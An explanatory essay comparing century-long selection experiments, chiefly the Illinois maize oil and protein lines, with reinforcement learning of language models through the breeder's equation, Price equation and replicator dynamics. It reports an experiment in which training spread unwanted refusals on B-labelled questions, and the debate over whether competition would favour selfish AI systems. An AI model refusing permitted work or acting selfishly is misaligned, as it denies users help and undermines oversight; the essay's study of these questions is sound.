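# What long-term selection experiments suggest about side effects and plateaus in extended reinforcement learning of language models

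## How a selection experiment and a reinforcement learning run work

In artificial selection, breeders measure a trait in a population of plants or animals, such as body weight or the oil content of a kernel, breed only from the individuals that score best, and repeat the process with their offspring. Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. Developers now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in a way that broadly resembles a breeding programme. The model produces many answers to a problem, a scorer grades them, and a small adjustment to the model makes answers like the better ones more likely next time.

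Selection experiments and reinforcement learning runs both try to increase one score over a long period, and both can change things that the score doesn't measure. Gains may also slow or stop. Biologists have tracked these effects in selected populations for decades, while long reinforcement learning runs on language models began only a few years ago, so the biologists' records may help identify some problems to watch for in training.

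Five of those records matter most for the comparison: maize, fruit flies, mice, chickens and the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The maize experiment began in Illinois in 1896 and is the only one more than a century old. The others run for decades, but generations are a better unit for them than years. Maize produces one generation a year, while *E. coli* produces several a day, and its record covers tens of thousands of generations.

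### Breeding from the best

A selection line is a closed population that an experimenter breeds, generation after generation, from the individuals with the highest (or lowest) values of one trait. The experimenter nearly always measures every candidate, keeps the top fraction as parents, raises their offspring in the same conditions and measures again. *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016) uses a fruit fly experiment as a teaching example. In each of 25 generations, the experimenters counted the bristles on 100 flies of each sex and bred from 25 of each. The bacteria are an exception, since nobody measures or picks them. They compete for food in a flask, and the fastest growers displace the rest.

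How far selection moves a line depends on why its members differ. An animal may be heavy because of its genes or because it had more to eat, and its offspring don't inherit the effect of the extra feed. An animal also passes on only one of its two copies of most genes, so its offspring don't inherit any benefit that came from having two particular copies together. They do inherit the effects of single copies, added together. Geneticists call the variation due to these effects additive genetic variance, and it is the part of inherited variation that selection can act on from one generation to the next.

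Heritability, written h², is additive genetic variance as a share of all the visible variation in a trait. It does not measure how "genetic" the trait is, though people often read it that way. Felsenstein (2015), in *Genetics of quantitative characters*, points out that if selection continues until every member of a line carries the same versions of the relevant genes, heritability within that line falls to zero. This happens because the genes, which still build the trait, no longer make one animal differ from another. According to Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, heritability is typically 50 per cent or more for mature body size and lowest for traits closely tied to survival and reproduction, such as fertility.

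The breeder's equation puts these pieces together:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their whole population. R is the direct response, the change in the population average one generation later. In Felsenstein's example, a breeder picks parents averaging 108 pounds from a population averaging 100, so S is 8 pounds. With a heritability of 0.4, R is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 pounds, and the next generation should average 103.2 pounds. The other 4.8 pounds of the parents' advantage came from their surroundings and from gene combinations that reproduction broke up.

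Strictly, the equation holds for only one generation, because selection changes how common each gene version is, and that changes h². Walsh finds that the equation works well enough for several generations in practice, but that the variances measured at the start lose essentially all their predictive power over the long run. To learn what happens by the hundredth generation, researchers therefore have to look at experiments that ran that long.

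A line also changes by chance, which is called genetic drift. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so in a small population a useful gene version can vanish because the few animals that had it happened to pass on their other copy. The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation by chance at the same rate as the real one. Nₑ is usually well below the actual number of individuals, because a few of them may be the parents of most of the next generation. Dairy farmers around the world, for example, use semen from a limited number of bulls, and Hill puts Nₑ for some modern cattle breeds at only about 100.

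Walsh gives a rule of thumb for when drift overpowers selection. If each copy of a gene version adds an amount a to a trait with standard deviation σ, and the breeder selects with intensity i (the selection differential divided by σ), the gene version has a reproductive edge of roughly s = i × a/σ. Chance largely determines its fate when 4Nₑs is far below 1, where Nₑ is the line's effective population size. For example, if i = 1 and the gene version adds a thousandth of a standard deviation, 4Nₑs is 0.08 in a line with an effective size of 20, and the gene version is about as likely to disappear as one with no effect. With an effective size of 2,000, 4Nₑs is 8, and selection strongly influences its fate. Small lines therefore lose much of their initial variation to chance before selection can use it.

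Mutation restores some variation. Hill estimates that it adds about 0.1 per cent to heritability per generation, which is negligible over ten generations but useful over a hundred.

### Why unselected traits move

A correlated response is a change in an unselected trait caused by its association with the selected one. One source is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. *Pleiotropy or linkage* explains that the gene's product may act on more than one target, or may belong to a chain of reactions with more than one downstream effect. If a version of a gene makes chickens both heavier and less fertile, a breeder who selects heavy birds also spreads low fertility.

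Two separate genes can have the same result when they lie close together on a chromosome, because offspring then tend to inherit them together. Geneticists call this non-random pairing of gene versions linkage disequilibrium. It fades over the generations as recombination, the reshuffling of chromosome segments when eggs and sperm form, separates the two genes, but recombination cannot separate two effects of a single gene.

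Walsh derives the size of the correlated response in an unselected trait Y when a breeder selects on trait X:

CR_Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r_A × σ_Y

Here i is the selection intensity on X, as above, h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y in the population. The important term is r_A, the genetic correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the additive genetic effects on X correlate with those on Y. If r_A is zero, Y does not change even under strong selection on X.

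To extend the 100-pound population with invented numbers, suppose weight has a standard deviation of 8 pounds, so that i = 1, and still has a heritability of 0.4. Suppose also that a second trait, Y, has a heritability of 0.25, a standard deviation of 10 units and a genetic correlation of −0.3 with weight. The expected change in Y is 1 × 0.63 × 0.5 × (−0.3) × 10, or about −0.95 units per generation. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily go unnoticed in one generation but would be clear after twenty.

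The correlation has to be genetic, and you can't tell whether it is by looking at the chosen parents. Good feed may make animals heavier and their coats glossier. The heaviest animals will then have glossy coats, but if the two traits share no genetic basis, their offspring will have ordinary coats.

### Controls, replicates and what happens when selection stops

A selected line's average can rise for reasons other than selection, such as better feed or a warmer laboratory. Experimenters therefore keep a control line, which they breed in the same conditions without selecting, and treat the difference between the two lines as the effect of selection. The fish experiment in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* included a control line.

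Experimenters use replicate lines to distinguish the effects of selection from drift. *Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid* describes a typical design, in which the experimenters randomly divided a population of small wasps into three selected and three control lines, each with 100 males and 100 females, and selected for seven generations. Drift pushes each line in its own random direction, so a change that appears in all three selected lines and in none of the controls is unlikely to be drift. Felsenstein notes that if all the replicates rise and fall together, the cause is probably something in their shared surroundings.

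Researchers use two more designs once a line has reached a plateau, a stretch in which the trait no longer rises although selection continues. The line may have run out of additive genetic variance. Alternatively, variance may remain, but natural selection opposes further change because the individuals that score best die earlier or leave fewer young. Such a loss of survival or reproduction is called a fitness cost.

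Reverse selection tests whether a line still has genetic variation in the selected trait. The experimenter breeds from the individuals at the opposite extreme, and if the trait moves back, some variation remained. Relaxed selection tests whether the trait reduces fitness. The experimenter stops choosing and lets the line breed freely, and if the high scorers were less fit, natural selection will start to move the average back towards its old value. In *Natural selection on sleep duration in Drosophila melanogaster*, for instance, researchers selected flies for long or short sleep over 13 generations, then let them mate at random within each line for 62 more. If a relaxed line doesn't change, it may have no variation left, or the trait may not reduce fitness. Reverse selection can distinguish between these explanations.

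### Sampling, scoring and updating a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) set out the standard terms in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The model being trained is the policy, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers have already pretrained the policy on a very large amount of text, and often trained it further on worked examples.

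A training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of complete outputs, or rollouts, which differ because the sampling is random. Each rollout then receives a score. If a problem has a known answer, or a piece of code has tests to pass, an ordinary program can check the result, and the reward is called verifiable. No program can check whether advice was helpful, so developers use a reward model, a separate network trained to predict a quality score, or prompt another language model to act as judge. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a process that uses all three scoring methods, with groups of 128 rollouts per prompt.

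The update works from the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than the average of its group. In the widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), it is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones. Clipping limits how much each update can gain by moving a token's probability away from its old value.

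Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem. When all the rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Microsoft AI discards prompts on which fewer than 10 per cent or more than 80 per cent of rollouts succeed.

Many versions of the method subtract a penalty that grows as the trained policy departs from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference policy. The departure is measured by the KL divergence, which is the average, over text that the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable that text is under the trained policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty is optional. *Self-ReSET* (2026), on training models to recover from unsafe reasoning, reports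 a run with the penalty set to zero, and the objective that Microsoft AI published has no such term.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. For a single token, it is −Σ p log p, summed over the candidates. With natural logarithms, two equally likely candidates give 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. As entropy falls, rollouts become more alike, until there is little difference between them to score. Microsoft AI steers entropy towards a target of 0.3 per token by raising or lowering the upper clipping limit during training.

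Pass@k, a related measure based on answers, is the share of problems that at least one of k rollouts solves. If one model always solves the same half of the problems in a test and never the rest, and another solves every problem half the time, both average 50 per cent on a single attempt. With eight attempts, the first model still scores 50 per cent and the second scores more than 99. Real models fall in between. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, before the paper's own training. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model averaged 43.8 per cent over eight attempts, and its pass@8 was 76.7 per cent.

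Run lengths range from tens of steps to thousands. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), on reasoning over long documents, used 50 to 100 steps, which took between 14 and 50 hours. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) used 200 steps. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), 300 steps on the larger of two models took 76 hours, most of it spent generating rollouts. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes more than 3,000 steps, with a fresh reference policy from time to time, and Microsoft AI reports gains over "many thousands of steps".

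A step is a less consistent unit than a generation. The long-document and Olympiad runs both used batches of 1,024 rollouts, eight for each of 128 prompts, but the Olympiad team updated the policy four times from each batch. Microsoft AI makes five updates before it refreshes the copy of the model that generates the rollouts.

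## The arithmetic that selection and policy training share

A generation of breeding and a step of training both change an average by making some variants more common and others rarer, so the same equations appear in both fields. The match is exact for a simplified policy, and one line of algebra gives both the correlated response and the change in entropy. Where a real language model differs from this policy in ways that matter, the comparison needs separate evidence.

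### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price devised a way to split the change in any average into two parts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a trait, z̄ is its average, and w is relative fitness, the factor by which a type's share of the population grows or shrinks. Cov is covariance, which is positive when types with high w tend to have high z, and zero when the two are unrelated. E is the average over the population.

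The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the change that comes from shifting the shares of each type while every type keeps its old value of z. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average difference in z between parents and their offspring, weighted by the number of offspring each parent leaves.

In the earlier example of breeding for weight, the selection term is +8 pounds, the difference between the parents' average weight and the population's. The transmission term is −4.8 pounds, the part of that difference their offspring did not inherit.

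The proof only rearranges a definition. Suppose type i has share q before and q′ after, and its trait goes from z to z′. Then

Σq′z′ − Σqz = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

Since q′ = wq, the sums on the right are the selection term and the transmission term. The equation is therefore true of any population, and w measures what happened to each type, but not why.

It also holds for a training step. The types are the possible answers to a prompt, their shares are the probabilities that the policy gives them, and w is an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. An answer of 400 tokens still has 400 tokens after the update, so the transmission term for length is zero, and the whole change in average length is Cov(w, length). Predicting that change requires a rule that connects w to the reward.

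### From fitness to reward

Evolutionary theory has such a rule, the replicator equation:

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄)

In the replicator equation, the share p_i of type i grows when its payoff r_i is above the population average r̄ and shrinks when it is below. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) connected this equation to the policy gradients used in reinforcement learning. The derivation is short for a policy that chooses among a fixed list of answers to one prompt.

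Such a policy keeps a raw score, or logit, y_i for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = e^(y_i) / Σe^(y_j). Its expected reward is r̄ = Σp_i r_i. Raising one logit takes probability from all the other answers, and the slope of expected reward in that direction is

∂r̄/∂y_i = p_i(r_i − r̄)

Plain gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this slope. It measures the size of a step by how far the logits move, although the same shift in a logit changes the probability of a common answer far more than that of a very rare one. Natural-gradient ascent measures the step by how much the probabilities change, which for small steps amounts to measuring it by KL divergence. It does this by multiplying the slopes by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix.

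For a softmax policy, the Fisher matrix turns any list of numbers v_i into p_i(v_i − v̄). The slopes above are exactly what it makes of the list of rewards. Its inverse therefore recovers the rewards, apart from a constant that the softmax ignores, and the logits move at the rate

dy_i/dt = r_i − r̄

A softmax probability p_i changes at a rate equal to p_i times the difference between its own logit's rate of change and the average rate. Here each logit changes at the rate r_i − r̄, which averages to zero, so the probability changes at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄). This is the replicator equation. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) reach the same result from biology in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*. They show that selection in an infinite population without mutation moves the shares of the types along the natural gradient of mean fitness.

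### What happens to properties nobody rewards

Over a small step of size η, the replicator equation changes each probability by ηp_i(r_i − r̄). Multiplying by any property z_i of the answers and adding up gives

Δz̄ = η Cov(r, z)

The mean of an unrewarded property changes by its covariance with reward, whether or not the property helps to earn the reward. Breeders call this a correlated response, though in animals only the genetic part of the covariance counts. In this simplified policy the whole covariance counts, because all of an answer's properties are passed on.

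If z is the reward itself, mean reward rises by η times the variance of reward. Otwinowski and LaMont give the biological version, Fisher's theorem, in which mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Selection does not change a population of equally fit types, just as training does not change a policy whose answers all earn the same score.

Entropy is also an average, the mean of −log p_i, but this property changes when the probabilities change, so its transmission term needs checking. A small change Δp_i alters −log p_i by −Δp_i/p_i. Weighting by p_i and adding up gives −ΣΔp_i, which is zero because the probabilities always total 1. To first order only the selection term remains. With A_i = r_i − r̄ as the advantage,

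ΔH = −η Cov(log p, A)

Entropy falls when more likely answers have higher advantages and rises when less likely answers do. Researchers have measured this relation in language models, and their experiments are described later, in the discussion of entropy collapse.

For example, a policy has three answers to a prompt, a short wrong one and two longer correct ones. Its mean reward is 0.5, and it takes a step of size 0.1.

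| Answer | Probability | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.025 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 400 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.015 |
| Long | 0.2 | 900 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.010 |

Mean length starts at 350 tokens and rises by −2.5 + 6 + 9 = 12.5 tokens, although length is not part of the reward. Entropy starts at 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and rises by about 0.017. If only the short answer is correct, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0 and every advantage changes sign, so mean length falls by 12.5 tokens and entropy by about 0.017 nats.

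With the original rewards, entropy rises only temporarily. Training keeps moving probability to the two correct answers until they are more likely than the short one, and the covariance then turns positive. Entropy peaks at about 1.09 nats, when the short answer has fallen to roughly a third of the probability, and then declines towards 0.67 nats as the medium answer approaches 60 per cent and the long one 40 per cent.

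Otwinowski and LaMont convert entropy H into an effective number of variants, e^H. On that scale, the policy goes from 2.8 answers to almost 3, then to just under 2. They describe selection as reducing diversity, which is consistent with the early rise here because they measure the loss from an even spread, where entropy is already at its maximum.

### How ordinary policy gradients differ

Most reinforcement learning does not use the natural gradient. In the simplest method that uses the ordinary gradient, each logit changes at a rate of p_i(r_i − r̄), so a rare answer's logit moves slowly however good the answer is. The extra factor p_i appears because the policy is seldom rewarded for an answer it seldom produces. The covariance rule still holds with p_i A_i in place of A_i.

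Hennes and colleagues show the effect of this in a simple game of matching pennies. The learner wins a round by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. They compared policy gradients with Hedge, a discrete-time equivalent of the replicator equation. Hedge's shortfall against the best fixed choice stayed roughly constant however long the game lasted. The shortfall of policy gradients grew with the length of the game, and grew in direct proportion to it when the researchers added a third option that always loses. By the time the opponent switched, policy gradients had made tails so improbable that its logit hardly moved.

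Their remedy is a one-line change that skips the gradient of the softmax. They prove that this is the same as applying the natural gradient at the output and the ordinary gradient everywhere else. The results from the game suggest that ordinary policy gradients may respond more slowly than selective breeding when the target reverses.

The replicator equation and gradient training also treat equally rewarded answers differently. In the three-answer example, the replicator equation raises the probabilities of the medium and long answers by 5 per cent each, so they stay in the ratio 3 to 2. An ordinary gradient step of the same nominal size raises the medium answer's probability by 2.1 per cent and the long answer's by only 1.6 per cent, although both earn the full reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove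 the general result for a policy that is a weighted mixture of fixed component policies: among components that share the highest reward, whichever starts out more likely keeps growing relative to the others.

In the three-answer case, the gap has no upper limit. Under exact ordinary gradients, e^(−y) falls at the same rate for both correct answers. It therefore approaches zero for the medium answer while it is still well above zero for the long one, and the medium answer's logit grows without bound. Given unlimited time, the medium answer's probability approaches one. An infinite biological population would keep both types, while a finite one would eventually lose one to drift, and which one would depend partly on chance. Ordinary policy gradients can thus lose diversity among equally good answers even without sampling noise.

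### Frank's general law

Frank argues that natural selection, Bayesian updating and most of the algorithms that train neural networks are special cases of one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ stands for the traits of a population or the parameters of a program. The force f is the slope of performance, the direction in which the score improves. The metric M rescales that push, so that the same force moves some directions further than others. The bias b covers changes that act on the parameters directly, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

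The methods differ mainly in what they use for M. Under natural selection, M is the matrix of variances and covariances among traits, and the covariances produce the correlated responses. Plain gradient ascent treats all directions alike. The natural gradient uses the inverse of the Fisher information. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, estimates a separate scale for each parameter from recent steps and adds momentum.

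Frank derives the formula from the Price equation and explicitly presents it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It fits a selection line that has run out of genetic variance, a line held back by fitness costs, and a training run whose rollouts all score the same, so fitting the formula does not show why progress slowed or stopped. Nor does the formula supply the values of M, f and b hundreds of steps ahead, which a forecast would need. Breeders have the same problem because a heritability measured at the start does not give them its later values.

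*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026), a working paper on applying replicator equations to institutions, makes a useful distinction between definitions, which fix notation, identities, which follow from definitions by algebra, and results about where a system ends up, which require conditions that have to be checked in each field. In its example, the fitter of two types stays at 1 per cent of the population because the process that turns one type into another keeps recreating its rival.

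### Where the mathematics stops

The derivations above gave each answer its own logit. A language model instead computes the probability of every answer to every prompt from one set of weights, so a step on one task also changes the others. To first order, a plain gradient step on task X changes the expected reward on task Y by η times the dot product of the two tasks' gradients. The dot product plays the role of a genetic covariance. Training on X helps Y if it is positive and harms Y if it is negative, and no theorem fixes the sign in advance.

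Barzdukas and colleagues produced an extreme case of this effect by training Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to imitate two characters in equal proportion. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they are labelled A and refuses when they are labelled B. "Bob" does the reverse. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero.

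The covariance rule explains why refusals on B rise from the first step. Alice earns a reward of roughly 0.6 on A and always refuses on B, while Bob earns nothing on A and never refuses on B. Each starts with probability 0.5, so the covariance between reward on A and refusal on B is positive, at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.15. The researchers planted this association deliberately, so their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can spread linked behaviours, but not how often ordinary models contain them.

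In a sexually reproducing population, recombination could eventually separate Alice's good answers from her refusals if different genes caused them. A policy has no recombination and no separate individuals. Its rollouts are samples from one model and leave no offspring, so the number of rollouts in a group is not an effective population size. A small group does add randomness to the update, because a good but rare answer may not be sampled. Otwinowski and LaMont point out that selection only reweights existing types and needs mutation or recombination to supply new ones. A language model gets its novelty from random sampling and from the way changes to shared weights affect other outputs.

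Training updates also have a direction. Mutations arise regardless of what the breeder wants, so the breeder has to wait for a useful one. The gradient gives an estimate, for every weight at once, of which way to move it to raise the reward. This can make training far faster per round than breeding, which is one reason not to equate a thousand steps with a thousand generations. Training can still produce side effects, because its updates are directed at raising the reward, not at avoiding other changes.

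If developers notice a regression in a language model and have kept an earlier checkpoint, they can restore exactly the model they had before, although they also lose the gains made since. A breeder whose line has lost a gene version can recover it only through a chance mutation, an outcross, or stored seed or frozen stock.

Developers can also change the reward during a run, just as breeders can change the trait they select for. But breeders can't switch off natural selection, which keeps acting on the population alongside their own choices. A policy is under no pressure besides the reward unless its developers add one, such as a KL penalty. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, so experiments with relaxed selection have no direct equivalent in a model that nobody is training.

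### The dispute over which comparison to use

Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether evolution is a good guide to AI training. Those who expect training to go wrong often point out that natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans invented contraception.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He considers animal breeding a better comparison, but draws a more tentative lesson from it. If people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects the result would probably hold across the present range of human behaviour, and might fail only far beyond present human abilities.

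In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reach a view similar to Christiano's, but about successive AI systems in a market rather than the training of a model. Dan Hendrycks had argued that competition among AI systems meets the minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in fitness) and will therefore favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development is more like domestication when foresighted designers choose the variants and the selection criteria. They accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous.

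Critics of the breeding comparison argue on online forums that breeders start with an animal whose traits they already know, while variation in a neural network is far less constrained, so selection may change something nobody is watching. They add that even dog breeding, with a familiar animal and a clear target, produced pugs that struggle to breathe. Others prefer natural selection as the model because humans, unlike animals in a breeding programme, moved from a narrow environment to one with vastly more options, and a powerful AI might do the same.

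A more basic objection is that lessons carry over only between processes that share the relevant causal mechanism, and that calling both processes optimisation does not show that they share it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies this test to the idea that AI capabilities will leap ahead as human ones did. Animals learn over billions of steps during their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and differences in reproduction only slightly change the traits of the next generation. Pope concludes that human evolution is a bad analogy for how AI training produces capabilities. Defenders of evolutionary comparisons answer that an analogy can still point to a danger, which researchers should then examine directly in AI systems.

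It is reasonable to require a shared mechanism before comparing breeding with policy training, and in one respect they have one. In both a flock of chickens and a softmax policy, unselected traits change because they covary with the selected score, and the mathematics is the same. Expectations based on recombination, drift or the survival of animals lack this support, and only evidence from training runs can show whether they hold for policy training.

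## Maize selected for oil and protein since 1896

The Illinois experiment began as an attempt to make maize more useful. Smith (1908) explained in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* that maize was the cheapest feed in the United States but contained too little protein, so farmers had to supplement it with more expensive feeds. Mills had found a market for maize oil and wanted kernels with more of it. Manufacturers of starch and syrup wanted less protein, and pig farmers wanted less oil because it made the meat soft. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, set out to learn whether breeding could raise or lower the kernel's protein and oil content.

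### One variety, four lines

Hopkins analysed 163 ears of one variety, Burr's White. The kernels on any one ear had much the same composition, so he could test a few rows and plant the rest. The ears differed widely, from 8.25 to 13.87 per cent protein and from 3.84 to 6.02 per cent oil. He planted the 24 ears with the most protein in one isolated plot and the 24 with the most oil in another. He planted the 12 with the least protein and the 12 with the least oil in two further plots. The descendants of these four groups are the original lines: High Protein, High Oil, Low Protein and Low Oil.

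The breeders normally kept one ear in five as seed. They chose from 120 ears per line until the 28th generation and from 60 after that (Leng, 1961, *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*). At first the wind spread pollen within each plot. Today workers pollinate by hand, aim for 100 crosses between 200 different plants in each line, and keep the best 12 ears (Heller, 2018, *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels*).

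With so few parents, each line's ancestry soon narrowed. In 1901 a drought nearly destroyed the High Protein crop, leaving only 60 ears good enough to analyse and only five of those fit to plant. A sister plot supplied more seed, but within a few years every maternal pedigree in the line led back to one ear grown in 1901. By generation 17, each of the four lines descended on the mother's side from just one of the original 163 ears, although many other plants had contributed pollen. By generation 70, inbreeding coefficients in all four exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that a plant's two copies of every gene descend from the same ancestral copy. Inbreeding this high might be expected to exhaust the lines' variation early.

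Weather also affects the results. The 1901 drought raised the average in High Protein by 1.8 percentage points, and a wet summer the next year lowered it again. To separate the effect of seed from that of weather, the breeders planted high-protein and low-protein kernels side by side in the same hill of soil. In 1899 they analysed 137 such pairs, and in 127 of them the plant from high-protein seed produced the ear with more protein.

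### How far the lines moved

The table shows average oil in the two oil lines and average protein in the two protein lines, as a percentage of the dry kernel. The generation 10 figures come from Smith, the generation 50 figures from Leng and Woodworth in *Illinois chemical strains*, and the last row from Leng.

| Generation | High Oil | Low Oil | High Protein | Low Protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
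| 0 (1896) | 4.70 | 4.70 | 10.92 | 10.92 |
| 10 (1906) | 7.37 | 2.66 | 14.26 | 8.64 |
| 50 (1949) | 15.36 | 1.01 | 19.45 | 4.91 |
| 59 to 61, averaged | 14.83 | 0.77 | 22.84 | 4.96 |

*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that at generation 61 the averages of the two oil lines differed by about 34 standard deviations of the original population, and those of the two protein lines by about 19. All four averages were more extreme than those of any unselected maize.

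The low lines plateaued first, and neither made progress after generation 76. Low Oil kernels eventually contained so little oil that the usual method could not detect it, and both lines germinated poorly. Hill presumes that Low Protein had reached the minimum protein a viable seed needs.

The high lines kept rising for longer. In trials that grew old and new seed together, High Oil rose from 16.1 per cent oil at generation 65 to 22.4 per cent at generation 100. High Protein rose from 22.8 per cent protein at generation 67 to 26.9 per cent at generation 99. After both lines had passed generation 100, Dudley concluded that neither had reached a limit.

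High Oil gained 0.22 points of oil per generation over the first nine generations and still gained 0.16 per generation from generation 59 to 100. Its realised heritability, which is the response divided by the advantage of the chosen parents, fell much further over roughly the same periods, from 0.50 to 0.08. By the breeder's equation, the chosen ears must have exceeded the line's average by about 0.4 points in the early period and about 2 points in the later one. The ears had come to differ more in oil content as the average rose, so the breeders could choose parents further above it.

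### Turning the lines round

After 48 generations, the breeders split off part of each line and selected it in the opposite direction. Three of the four reverse lines appeared to respond within two generations, while Reverse Low Oil showed little change.

After 12 generations of reversed selection, every ear of Reverse High Protein had less protein than any ear of High Protein, and by generation 31 the line had nearly as little as Low Protein. Its protein then stayed level for 32 generations, and its plants became unusually uniform. Reverse Low Protein started from a line with about 5 per cent protein and reached 17.6 per cent in 2015, far above the 10.9 per cent of the original variety. Heller found that it was still rising, at about the same rate as High Protein had from 1896 to 1977. Half a century of selection for low protein, in a line descended from very few ears, had not removed the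 gene versions that raise protein.

The breeders also reversed the direction of selection twice in one line. After selecting Reverse High Oil for less oil for seven generations, they selected part of it for more oil again. This new line, Switchback High Oil, was still gaining oil at generation 100.

A later attempt to reverse Low Protein began after some 90 generations of selection for low protein. Unlike the earlier reversal, it produced no increase in protein over 16 generations. Measured protein jumped in 2008, but Heller, who restarted the work from older seed, concludes that seed or pollen from another line had probably contaminated the plants. Low Protein therefore apparently had little usable variation left by the time the breeders abandoned it, though it had plenty at generation 48.

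### Forecasts that failed

At three points in the experiment, researchers used the record so far to predict later results. Leng compared their 12 predictions with the actual results.

After ten generations, Edward East fitted curves that levelled off in all four lines. Over the next 18 generations, only Low Protein levelled off, and High Oil gained more than it had before. After 28 generations, Winter expected High Protein and High Oil to keep rising and the two low lines to change little. High Oil kept rising, but High Protein stopped rising at about generation 38, and Low Protein began to fall again after some 20 generations without responding to selection.

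Woodworth and colleagues made the third set of predictions after 50 generations, and all four were wrong. They expected that over the next ten generations High Oil would gain 1.8 points, Low Protein would lose 0.7, and Low Oil and High Protein would not change. High Oil gained only 0.5 points and Low Protein lost only 0.2. Low Oil continued to fall, and High Protein, which had seemed to have plateaued, gained 3.3 points.

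At least nine of the 12 predictions failed. Some lines stopped responding to selection when researchers expected them to continue, and others started responding again after seeming exhausted for decades.

Leng then tested the breeder's equation, using the heritability realised in one ten-generation period to predict the response in the next. Of 24 predictions, 14 were too high, five were too low and five were reasonably accurate. If the early rates of decline in Low Oil had continued, its oil content would have reached zero within 10 to 20 generations.

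Leng predicted oil content more accurately by dividing it into its parts. Most of the oil is in the germ, the part of the kernel that grows into a new plant, so the total depends mainly on how large the germ is and how oily it is. Between generations 6 and 40 of High Oil, the germ grew from 14 to 21.5 per cent of the kernel, while its oil content rose only from 42 to 47 per cent. Extending both trends to generation 60 gave 14.9 per cent oil for the whole kernel, compared with 17.2 from the breeder's equation and an actual figure of 14.8.

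Leng already knew the result when making that calculation, so later generations are a fairer test. Leng expected Low Oil to reach its limit in another 10 to 20 years, and it made no progress after generation 76, about 15 years later. Leng expected High Oil to gain about one point per ten generations, and it gained about 1.6. Knowing which part of the trait was changing evidently helped, though the forecasts weren't exact. Leng found no similar way to divide protein content and no sound basis for predicting the protein lines.

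### Two plateaus in High Protein

High Protein has stalled twice. During the first plateau, its average protein content was 19.9 per cent in 1940, fell as low as 17.6 per cent, and was 19.2 per cent in 1947, according to an earlier note also called *Illinois chemical strains*. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but the breeders did not add nitrogen fertiliser to the plots until generation 53. Dudley reports that the gain per generation then rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points, and realised heritability from 0.07 to 0.12.

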